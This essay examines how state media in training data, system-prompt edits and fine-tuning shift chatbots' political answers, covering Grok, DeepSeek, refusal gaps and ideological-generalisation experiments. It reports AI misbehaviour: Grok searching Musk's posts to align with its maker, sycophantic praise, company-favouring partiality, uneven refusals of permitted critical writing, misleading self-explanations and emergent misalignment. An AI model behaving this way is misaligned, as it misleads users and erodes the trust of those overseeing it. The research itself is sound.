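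OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the team tested whether the companies' models could recite the material. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it supplied something close to the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

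A model might memorise state text without repeating its views in other answers, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the text changed a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three separate versions. One was trained on the scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. The team saved copies of each version during this training, up to 64,000 documents, and gave every copy the same English training in answering questions. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each copy's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

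After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also shifted its answers in the government's favour, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it was. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

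The model learned from news articles to defend the government, without instructions from the researchers, and later training in English did not remove the effect. Experiments with narrow fine-tuning have found that much smaller datasets can also change a model's politics. But the Llama experiment probably exaggerates how strongly state media affect a commercial model. Models tend to be influenced more by text they process late in training, and this one processed the state text after everything except its training to answer questions.

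### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media influence commercial models mainly through Chinese text, the models should give answers more favourable to Beijing when prompted in Chinese. To test this, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. They rated the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, the latter no different from guessing.

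With a model instead of people as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. It rose from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party. In one example from the Associated Press's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that whether it is one depends on the definition.

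DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. This would make sense if DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the official line in every language. A larger share of Chinese text in its pretraining might also have contributed.

People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China than people who write in English do, which could explain the difference between the languages. The Llama experiment only partly addresses this objection. Scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages, but web pages in China are also censored, and there is no uncensored Chinese internet to train on for comparison.

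The team therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably to the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a similar result for 38 countries with GPT-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model. These are correlations, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could have a more benign explanation on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. I find the argument persuasive for China, where they could trace the text itself, but less settled elsewhere.

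### Ten models and an unexplained gap

The Oversight Board's researchers wrote every prompt in English, so the language of the question cannot account for their results. They sent all the prompts from Australia, asking about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. They repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

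On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. A general tendency to refuse requests about repressive countries does not seem to explain the gap, because the models refused 41% of requests for an opinion in each group. They also refused more than 90% of requests involving violence in each group, though rates that high leave little room for a difference.

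Individual models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests for critical material about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%, so a developer can evidently build a capable model with almost no gap between the two. Some of the smaller figures may be unreliable. For instance, the report says Gemini 3 Flash never refused such requests, but one of its tables lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

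The board warns that models' explanations are not reliable accounts of why they behave as they do. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not apply in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Xi on the grounds that it would not produce one about any political leader, but it wrote one about Donald Trump in all five attempts.

The idea that models have absorbed each country's speech laws cannot explain Claude Sonnet 4's refusals about Taiwan. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, yet the model refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything close to the dispute with Beijing as sensitive, but the refusals alone are not enough to tell whether it learned this from web text or from Anthropic's later training.

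The Oversight Board says it cannot determine what caused the overall gap. It lists biases in the training data, the combined effects of different alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and suspects that later training produced the more consistent behaviour. Suzor, a board member who worked on the study, also acknowledges in *An Export We Don't Want* that the cause cannot be determined.

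### What each explanation would let a government deny

Deliberate influence is the most convincing explanation for why DeepSeek's models follow the party line. The state publishes its demands, the company helped draft the standard, and the models keep to the official line even in English on American computers. China's government could hardly deny wanting this in general, but it could disown a particular answer by blaming an overzealous company. The company could reply that it was only trying to pass the test. Their records of rejected and corrected answers might show who was right.

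The make-up of the available text better explains why American models answer differently in Chinese. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and the Associated Press reports that they found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to steer chatbots. Beijing wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, often before chatbots were popular, so it probably wasn't aiming them at ChatGPT.

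A government could make that denial just as easily if it became false. After reading the study, it could publish more free articles to influence models and still say they were meant for human readers. Roberts expects authoritarian governments to rely on the method more as they recognise its effect, according to The Gold Report, a newsletter. Tracing a model's phrases to state media would show where the text came from, but not why the state published it. A memo about chatbots would be much better evidence of intent, as would a large network of websites that web crawlers collect but almost nobody visits.

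Developers' caution could explain many of the English-language refusals. According to The Gold Report, Suzor suggested that a safety feature may be protecting users in countries where insulting a ruler can lead to prison, and that companies have given the problem too little attention. The board's data offer some support for the first idea. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against it in permissive places. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that its newer models are less likely to refuse unnecessarily.

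If a model refuses requests because the company that built it is cautious, a government benefits without ordering anything or publishing material to influence the model. But a company that had yielded to private government pressure could also claim caution, and its model might refuse the same requests. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, including requests made during training. Disclosure would reveal actual requests, but a company that had only guessed what a government wanted would have none to report.

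## Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions in its own app and on X, the social network Musk also owns, where anyone can read its replies. It doesn't decide permits or benefits, but it allows an unusual comparison between political behavior that was instructed in writing and political behavior that may not have been. People at xAI gave Grok written political instructions on several occasions. On another occasion, Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering, and nobody outside the company has found an instruction that told it to.

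### Two written instructions and who found them

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked it to list every instruction it followed when looking for sources on who spreads the most disinformation on X. According to eWeek, the list included a rule to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The rule was in Grok's system prompt. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots of the exchange to a user who calls himself "Wyatt Walls" and posts about AI and law.

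Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said the company reversed it once users complained. If his account is accurate, the employee may have acted like an over-eager permit officer who guesses what would please the person at the top and mistakenly puts it in writing.

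Grok's own replies revealed the second instruction. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) described how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Musk had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for such a genocide. When a user asked Grok why it was so obsessed with the subject, it answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

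xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to monitor Grok around the clock, but it did not name the person. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* adds that Grok's own account of the instruction is weak evidence, because language models often make things up.

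Outsiders discovered both changes quickly, but the discoveries didn't show who had wanted them. xAI could still blame whoever typed the instruction. To test that explanation, an investigator would need xAI's internal records of who edited the prompt and what, if anything, they had been told beforehand.

### How far a short instruction could move Grok

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters measured the effect of these prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk complained publicly about an answer that called right-wing violence deadlier, and promised a fix. With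 the prompt of 6 July, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok associated the left with more violence.

xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these prompts, and that version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests the prompts caused much of the slant in the public Grok, assuming both versions ran on the same underlying model.

But the instructions did not control Grok precisely. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. PolitiFact recounts that after xAI added the "politically incorrect" line, Grok made antisemitic comments and referred to Hitler. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and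 withdrew the line for a time.

### Grok 4 searches for Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes checked what Musk thought before giving an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, paid for an account to see for himself and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word.

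The app displayed a summary of Grok's reasoning, which began with statements that Grok had no personal opinions and that searching might help with a controversial topic. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, before answering "Israel". According to the summary, Musk's view "could provide context, given his influence".

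Other users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's opinion on other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* lists abortion, the First Amendment and American immigration policy. A question about the best type of mango did not lead to such a search.

Grok readily repeated its system prompt to Willison, and the text did not include an instruction to defer to Musk, which would have been the obvious explanation, especially after February. For controversial questions, the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all sides. The instructions for the search tool did not mention Musk either. This is good evidence against a hidden instruction but not proof, because Grok could have left something out when it recited the text.

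Willison's best guess was that Grok often searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought it quite likely that nobody had intended this. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and compared both sides' arguments at length, which supported his guess. In another user's test, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". The answer may therefore have depended on whose opinion Grok looked up, but its responses vary between attempts, so a handful of them can't establish that.

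On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion but, because it knew xAI had made it, searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". To fix this, xAI added another written instruction, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) later recorded a separate change, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences.

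### From knowing its maker to following its owner

If Willison and xAI are right, Grok's behaviour came from a combination of ordinary facts. Its system prompt identified xAI as its builder, and its training text included plenty about who owned xAI. A question addressed to "you" called for an opinion, which Grok's responses denied it had, but Grok had a tool it could use to find a substitute. None of these is an instruction to favour Musk, and a developer could put them all in place without thinking about politics.

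These facts don't explain why Grok treated the owner's opinion as a suitable substitute. Human writing contains many examples of employees and spokespeople giving their employer's view when asked for their own, and the model may have continued that pattern. Later training could also have encouraged it, if the people or programs scoring Grok's answers tended to give higher scores to those that agreed with Musk. We can't use Grok's displayed reasoning to choose between these explanations, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The searches are firmer evidence because Grok ran them.

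An AI administrator could make a similar inference. Suppose the permit office's system prompt names the ministry, and no rule clearly settles a borderline application. A model with web access might look up the minister's speeches about the applicant's neighbourhood and decide accordingly, even if the ruler had chosen none of its training examples.

The search also let users see what Grok was doing. A model trained on Musk's posts could repeat his view without searching, leaving users no list of searches to record. An instruction that stops the searching does not remove what the model learned about Musk in training.

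### The Washington Post test and trans rights

A later test suggested that Grok did not simply copy Musk. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers. It gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model, but less often than left-leaning ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%.

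On trans rights, however, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened on certain topics. Grok's answers do appear to have changed. The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking’* reported that Grok disagreed with Musk on trans rights in early 2025, and in May 2025 Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that it often contradicted him on transgender issues.

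The percentages depend heavily on how the Post asked its questions. The Post limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, tested what happened without those limits. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% in the Post's test to 62% without the word limit and 34% without any system prompt. It fell to 15.8% once the critique also dropped questions built around fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 43.3% to zero. The critique did not retest Grok, so nobody knows whether Grok's answer on trans rights would still be one-sided after the same changes.

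Better evidence of deliberate political training comes from inside the company. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a February 2025 investigation, drew on internal documents and seven current and former employees. xAI told the workers who rated Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology", and gave them sample answers marked as good or as violations of its principles. One sample said that white people could experience racism but that the effects might differ from those on marginalised groups. xAI marked it as a violation because the answer should have been an unqualified "yes". In late 2024 xAI also began a project on "political neutrality", in which workers challenged Grok on subjects including gender identity and fine-tuned its responses.

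xAI therefore did train Grok on the topic where it later agreed with Musk. But the reported rules don't tell anyone to copy his opinions, and one of them tells raters that Grok should not impersonate Musk unless a user asks. The general aim was not secret either. In March 2026 an xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported.

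A general push against "woke" answers would probably move Grok to the right on trans rights whether or not anyone at xAI had Musk's position in mind. Musk's posts or articles about him in the training text could also have influenced the model. And because the Post asked about many topics, Grok could have matched Musk on one of them by coincidence. A more informative test would use topics on which Musk disagrees with most American conservatives. If Grok repeatedly agreed with him on those topics, a general conservative slant would not explain the match, though Grok could still have learned his views without anyone planning it.

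### Unwelcome praise and three explanations for loyalty

A model that favours its owner can harm the owner's reputation. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, meaning questions designed to make it misbehave. But many of the questions were open-ended, as The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* pointed out. The praise made Musk look ridiculous, and a ruler would have a similar problem if a permit model approved every application from the ruler's cousin.

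The embarrassment is some evidence that nobody ordered these particular answers, but xAI may still have trained Grok to be kind to Musk and overdone it.

A larger study looked for a milder kind of loyalty. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They wanted to know whether a company's models were unusually kind to that company, after allowing for some stories being worse than others and some models being kinder in general. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, xAI's models average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two groups. The partiality of xAI's models is then

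(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15.

The real estimate for xAI was 0.148, the highest of the seven companies. DeepSeek's was 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, while the study found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. A user reading one answer would probably not notice a difference of this size. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering on Israel and Gaza. Asked how a reader should change their behaviour towards xAI because of the post, Grok 4.3 recommended no change and praised the company's transparency and speed. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was especially favourable, so it is not typical.

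Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which could overlap. A company may have trained or prompted its model to protect the company. It may have done so by accident, for instance by training the model on writing by employees who speak well of the company. Or the model may have developed the tendency itself, because protecting its maker's reputation served some other goal it had. Finke and Casper say they can't tell from their data which is right, and they ask the companies to study and report how they shape their models' attitudes towards their makers.

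The accidental explanation best fits Grok's July searches, because the prompt did not ask for them and xAI moved to stop them within days. That doesn't show what caused the 2026 models' partiality or their agreement with Musk on trans rights. xAI could also have added its line about independent analysis while continuing to reward answers that Musk liked. Outsiders who could only question Grok and read its published prompts could not have known.

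## Two hundred economics answers that shifted a model's politics

Outsiders could not retrain Grok to find out what had shaped its politics. In an experiment, researchers can choose the training examples and compare the same model before and after training. Several teams have done this and found that training a model on one subject also changes its answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) call a political shift of this kind ideological generalisation in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Their experiment comes closest to what a ruler might try, because the training examples were sober answers about economics that did not discuss the other topics on which the model's answers changed.

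### Earlier experiments with political and harmful examples

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used openly political topics. They collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each without naming the leaning. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on about 1,000 answers from one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race gave strongly right-leaning answers about science.

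Training Llama 2 on 100 answers about gender was enough to shift its answers on race and the economy left or right, though 100 right-leaning ones hardly affected its answers on immigration. The shift also persisted when the researchers mixed 1,000 political answers with about 50,000 ordinary ones. However, their prompt asked the models for answers with a distinct political leaning, which may have brought out differences that an ordinary question would not.

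Other research found that training data can have broad effects without being political or even expressing an opinion. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for incorrect answers without showing it any examples.

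Researchers still disagree about the cause, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes as contested. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models. On this view, narrow training brings out a character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They found that the misbehaviour weakened as the model's internal representation of a question grew more distant from those of its training examples (the average correlation between misbehaviour and distance was −0.73). Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 models with downloadable weights, and only two showed it consistently, according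 to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

The two explanations have different implications for a ruler who trains a model on permit files. If the training brings out a character, such as a party loyalist, that character could appear in any task the model performs. If the effect depends on how similar a task is to the training data, it might carry over to building inspections but be weaker when the model handles disability benefits.

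### What the economics answers contained

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer was to tax consumption at low rates, on the grounds that taxes on capital do a lot of economic damage. The left-leaning answer was to tax wealth and capital gains progressively, and the balanced answer was to weigh efficiency against fairness and administrative cost.

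All the answers were in dry, academic prose, with no slurs or conspiracy theories. The researchers describe them as factually defensible and able to pass moderation, the screening AI companies use to catch objectionable material. The team used keyword filters and manual review to keep other topics out, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on each set of answers.

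To measure the effect, they asked each copy about ten other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste, and had GPT-4.1 score every answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The ideological shift is

shift = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before fine-tuning.

For example, if a model's answers about prison sentences averaged 0.55 before training and 0.30 after, the shift would be −0.25, a move to the right. The researchers asked each question five times and averaged the results.

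### Opposite shifts on unrelated topics

The models trained on right-leaning and left-leaning economics shifted in opposite directions, by an average of −0.19 and +0.17 respectively across the ten subjects. The shifts were −0.32 and +0.20 on criminal justice, and −0.17 and +0.23 on health and medicine. Answers also shifted on everyday matters such as holiday planning and food, but barely changed on questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Both models scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard test of school mathematics, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the political shift.

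The training also affected how the models chose between physical directions. In everyday situations, such as at a fork in the road, the right-trained models chose right somewhat more often than before, and the left-trained models chose left more often. No trainer would have wanted this effect, and it suggests that the models partly learned word associations, which are cruder than a political outlook.

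The judge and the models it scored were all versions of GPT-4.1, so the judge might have reacted to the models' style. To check, the researchers turned 159 questions into a choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option, labeled A and B, and counted how often each model picked each option. The right-trained model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-trained one 84%, which is good evidence that the shift doesn't depend on the judge.

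The researchers also gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original model was slightly closer to Democrats, by 0.047 on a scale of similarity. Left-leaning training increased this gap to 0.072, and right-leaning training reduced it to 0.008. By this measure, right-leaning training moved the model to the right, but only to a point about equally close to both parties.

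The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by 0.11 on criminal justice and by smaller amounts on most other subjects. Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the model they started with. The original model leaned left on the Pew questions, so training that brought it nearer the middle would also appear as a rightward shift. In a government office, an honest attempt at balance could therefore look like a political intervention to anyone who thought the old model was neutral.

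The team repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model. The shifts went the same way but were weaker, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 for left-leaning ones. Balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The forced-choice results fell in the expected order. Gemma chose the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training. The direction of the effect seems fairly robust, but its size depends on the model and how it is measured.

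### Extreme answers on both sides

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views, such as race science, and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). Many of these prompts are requests to argue for an extreme view, so the researchers separately asked the model eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each.

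| Training data | Hard-right test | Hard-left test | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |

The right-trained model's score on the hard-right test tripled, but its score on the hard-left test rose slightly more, which a simple move to the right can't explain. The balanced model also reached 0.28 on the hard-right test, so the right-leaning content of the training data may not explain the right-trained model's score there either. Perhaps training on academic prose made the models more willing to discuss any premise as a serious proposition, even an ugly one.

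The models differed more clearly on the open questions. The balanced model never gave an extreme answer, while the right-trained model did 28% of the time, and 70% of the time when the question was about Jewish people. With only eight questions, the overall figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 7% to 48%). The "extreme" label is also debatable for some answers. One of the paper's examples is the claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, a common argument in mainstream politics. But another is the claim that differences in behaviour between racial groups are substantially inherited, even though nothing in the training answers was about race.

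### Could five examples have done the same?

The training might have added little if GPT-4.1 already associated free-market economics with conservative views on other subjects. To find out, the researchers used few-shot prompting, which places a few examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples.

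On new economics questions, the prompted model came close to the fine-tuned one. Right-leaning examples shifted its answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for right-leaning fine-tuning. On other subjects, the result depended on which side the examples favored. Left-leaning examples moved the model's answers on criminal justice by +0.18, almost as far as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved them slightly to the left, by +0.07, whereas right-leaning fine-tuning moved them by −0.28.

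Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting takes little compute and previews the direction in which fine-tuning will shift a model, and that fine-tuning shifts it further. Their results support this for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, the prompted model's shift was close to zero on most subjects and sometimes went in the wrong direction, so anyone who relied on the preview would have badly underestimated the effect of training. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompted model received five examples and the fine-tuned model received 200.

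*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning markedly shifted the ideology of three models, while explicit prompts added only minor refinements. But Grok's behavior changed after edits to its system prompt, which shows that instructions can also have a large effect, at least on a more capable model.

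### Tone, workplace advice and neutral data

The wording of the economics answers mattered as well as their content. Graham and colleagues rewrote them in the friendly style of ChatGPT without changing the substance. After training on the rewritten answers, the right-leaning model's shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, and it almost stopped volunteering extreme answers. The left-leaning model's shift shrank much less, from +0.20 to +0.17.

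In another experiment, the researchers rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. A reviewer who checked the food-safety facts would have approved the rewritten answers, but a model trained on them became more sympathetic to pseudoscience. When users described dangerous false beliefs, such as a reason to stop taking insulin, it scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original model.

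The researchers suspect that the model infers what kind of person would write the answers, then answers questions on other subjects as that person would. Some of their results fit this idea. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, as a real professor of music might. The trainer chooses the examples, but associations in the pretraining text determine which character the model infers from them.

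The workplace dataset is the closest to ordinary administration. It contains 50 questions that a personnel department might face, answered in the style of a human resources consultant. When asked about requiring everyone to return to the office five days a week, the consultant urges caution because the rule would fall hardest on carers and disabled employees. Training on these answers shifted GPT-4.1's politics on the ten unrelated subjects by +0.15, about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics answers. A set of only 62 slanted questions on practical business and finance produced about three quarters of the effect of the academic economics answers. An employer could easily assemble such a dataset without intending to change what the model says about criminal justice.

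As a remedy, the team mixed the economics answers with an equal number of neutral ones on topics such as programming and productivity. This nearly eliminated the right-leaning model's average shift, which fell to −0.02 and remained statistically significant on only two of the ten subjects. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original lean to the left, which the right-leaning examples had to overcome. Chen and colleagues found an effect even when neutral examples outnumbered political ones fifty to one, so no particular ratio can be assumed safe for every model.

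### Sports teams and a failed prediction

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a subtler cue. He fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on answers to one question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy trained on 99 examples naming teams from the American South, such as Clemson football, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Because Americans associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics, Terry predicted that the models would shift in those directions.

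Terry had chosen nine political questions in advance. Each model rated its support for something, such as gay marriage or the Republican Party, from 0 to 9, and he recorded the probabilities it gave to different numbers. The original model put more than 95% of the probability on one number for eight of the nine questions.

Both fine-tuned models changed, but not as he had predicted. The two models usually gave similar answers, which spread over more numbers than the original's and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. Both supported abortion and supported gun rights more than the original did. They often rated the American immigration enforcement agency 0, while the original gave it 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage 1, while the original almost always gave it 9.

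Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. Some explanations were coherent, but the Southern model, after rating gay marriage 1, sometimes replied that it had meant 9 or that marriage equality was a basic human right. The coastal model explained a rating for abortion with a remark about taco ingredients. Terry suggests two possible reasons for the new ratings but doesn't claim to know which is right. The models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to deny having, or the training may have damaged their coherence and made the ratings partly noise.

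In other conditions, training on a trivial preference can shift a model's politics. In one experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers by someone who preferred country music to hip-hop. The model moved right on all ten unrelated subjects and gave extreme answers to 51% of the open questions. One likely reason for the difference is that the music answers included reasons and values, such as a wish for children's songs with clean lyrics, whereas Terry's examples gave only the name of a team. But the experiments also used different models, training settings and tests, so comparing them can't establish that the reasons caused the difference.

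If reasons matter, a permit office would convey more of an official outlook to its model by training it on decisions with full written explanations than by training it on a list of approvals and refusals. The explanations would also give an investigator reviewing the training data more to read.

### What a ruler could expect from such training

Suppose the governing party favours low taxes and light regulation, and the permit office fine-tunes its model on 200 sober economics answers by the party's advisers. Based on the GPT-4.1 results, the model would probably take the party's side on other economic questions and might lean the same way on crime or schools. That still falls short of favouring party members. The argument for light regulation applies equally to an opposition supporter and a loyalist who want to open a shop, and nothing in the economics answers distinguishes between them.

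The ruler may also combine political views differently from the pretraining text. These experiments mostly measured left and right in the American sense, and a model that has learned from American writing may associate generous welfare with lenient policing. If a ruler wants generous welfare and harsh policing, training the model to favor generous welfare could also make it favor lenient policing. The ruler's staff would then have to add examples about policing, and perhaps about other subjects on which the model guessed wrong, and the training data would become harder and harder to pass off as ordinary economics.

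Spillover could also expose the ruler. If an applicant asks the permit system an idle question about a religious minority and it replies with a slur, journalists will ask how the office trained it. The ruler could still blame the training data. Graham and colleagues' workplace experiment makes that excuse more believable, because it produced a broad political shift with material that a department could use for ordinary reasons.

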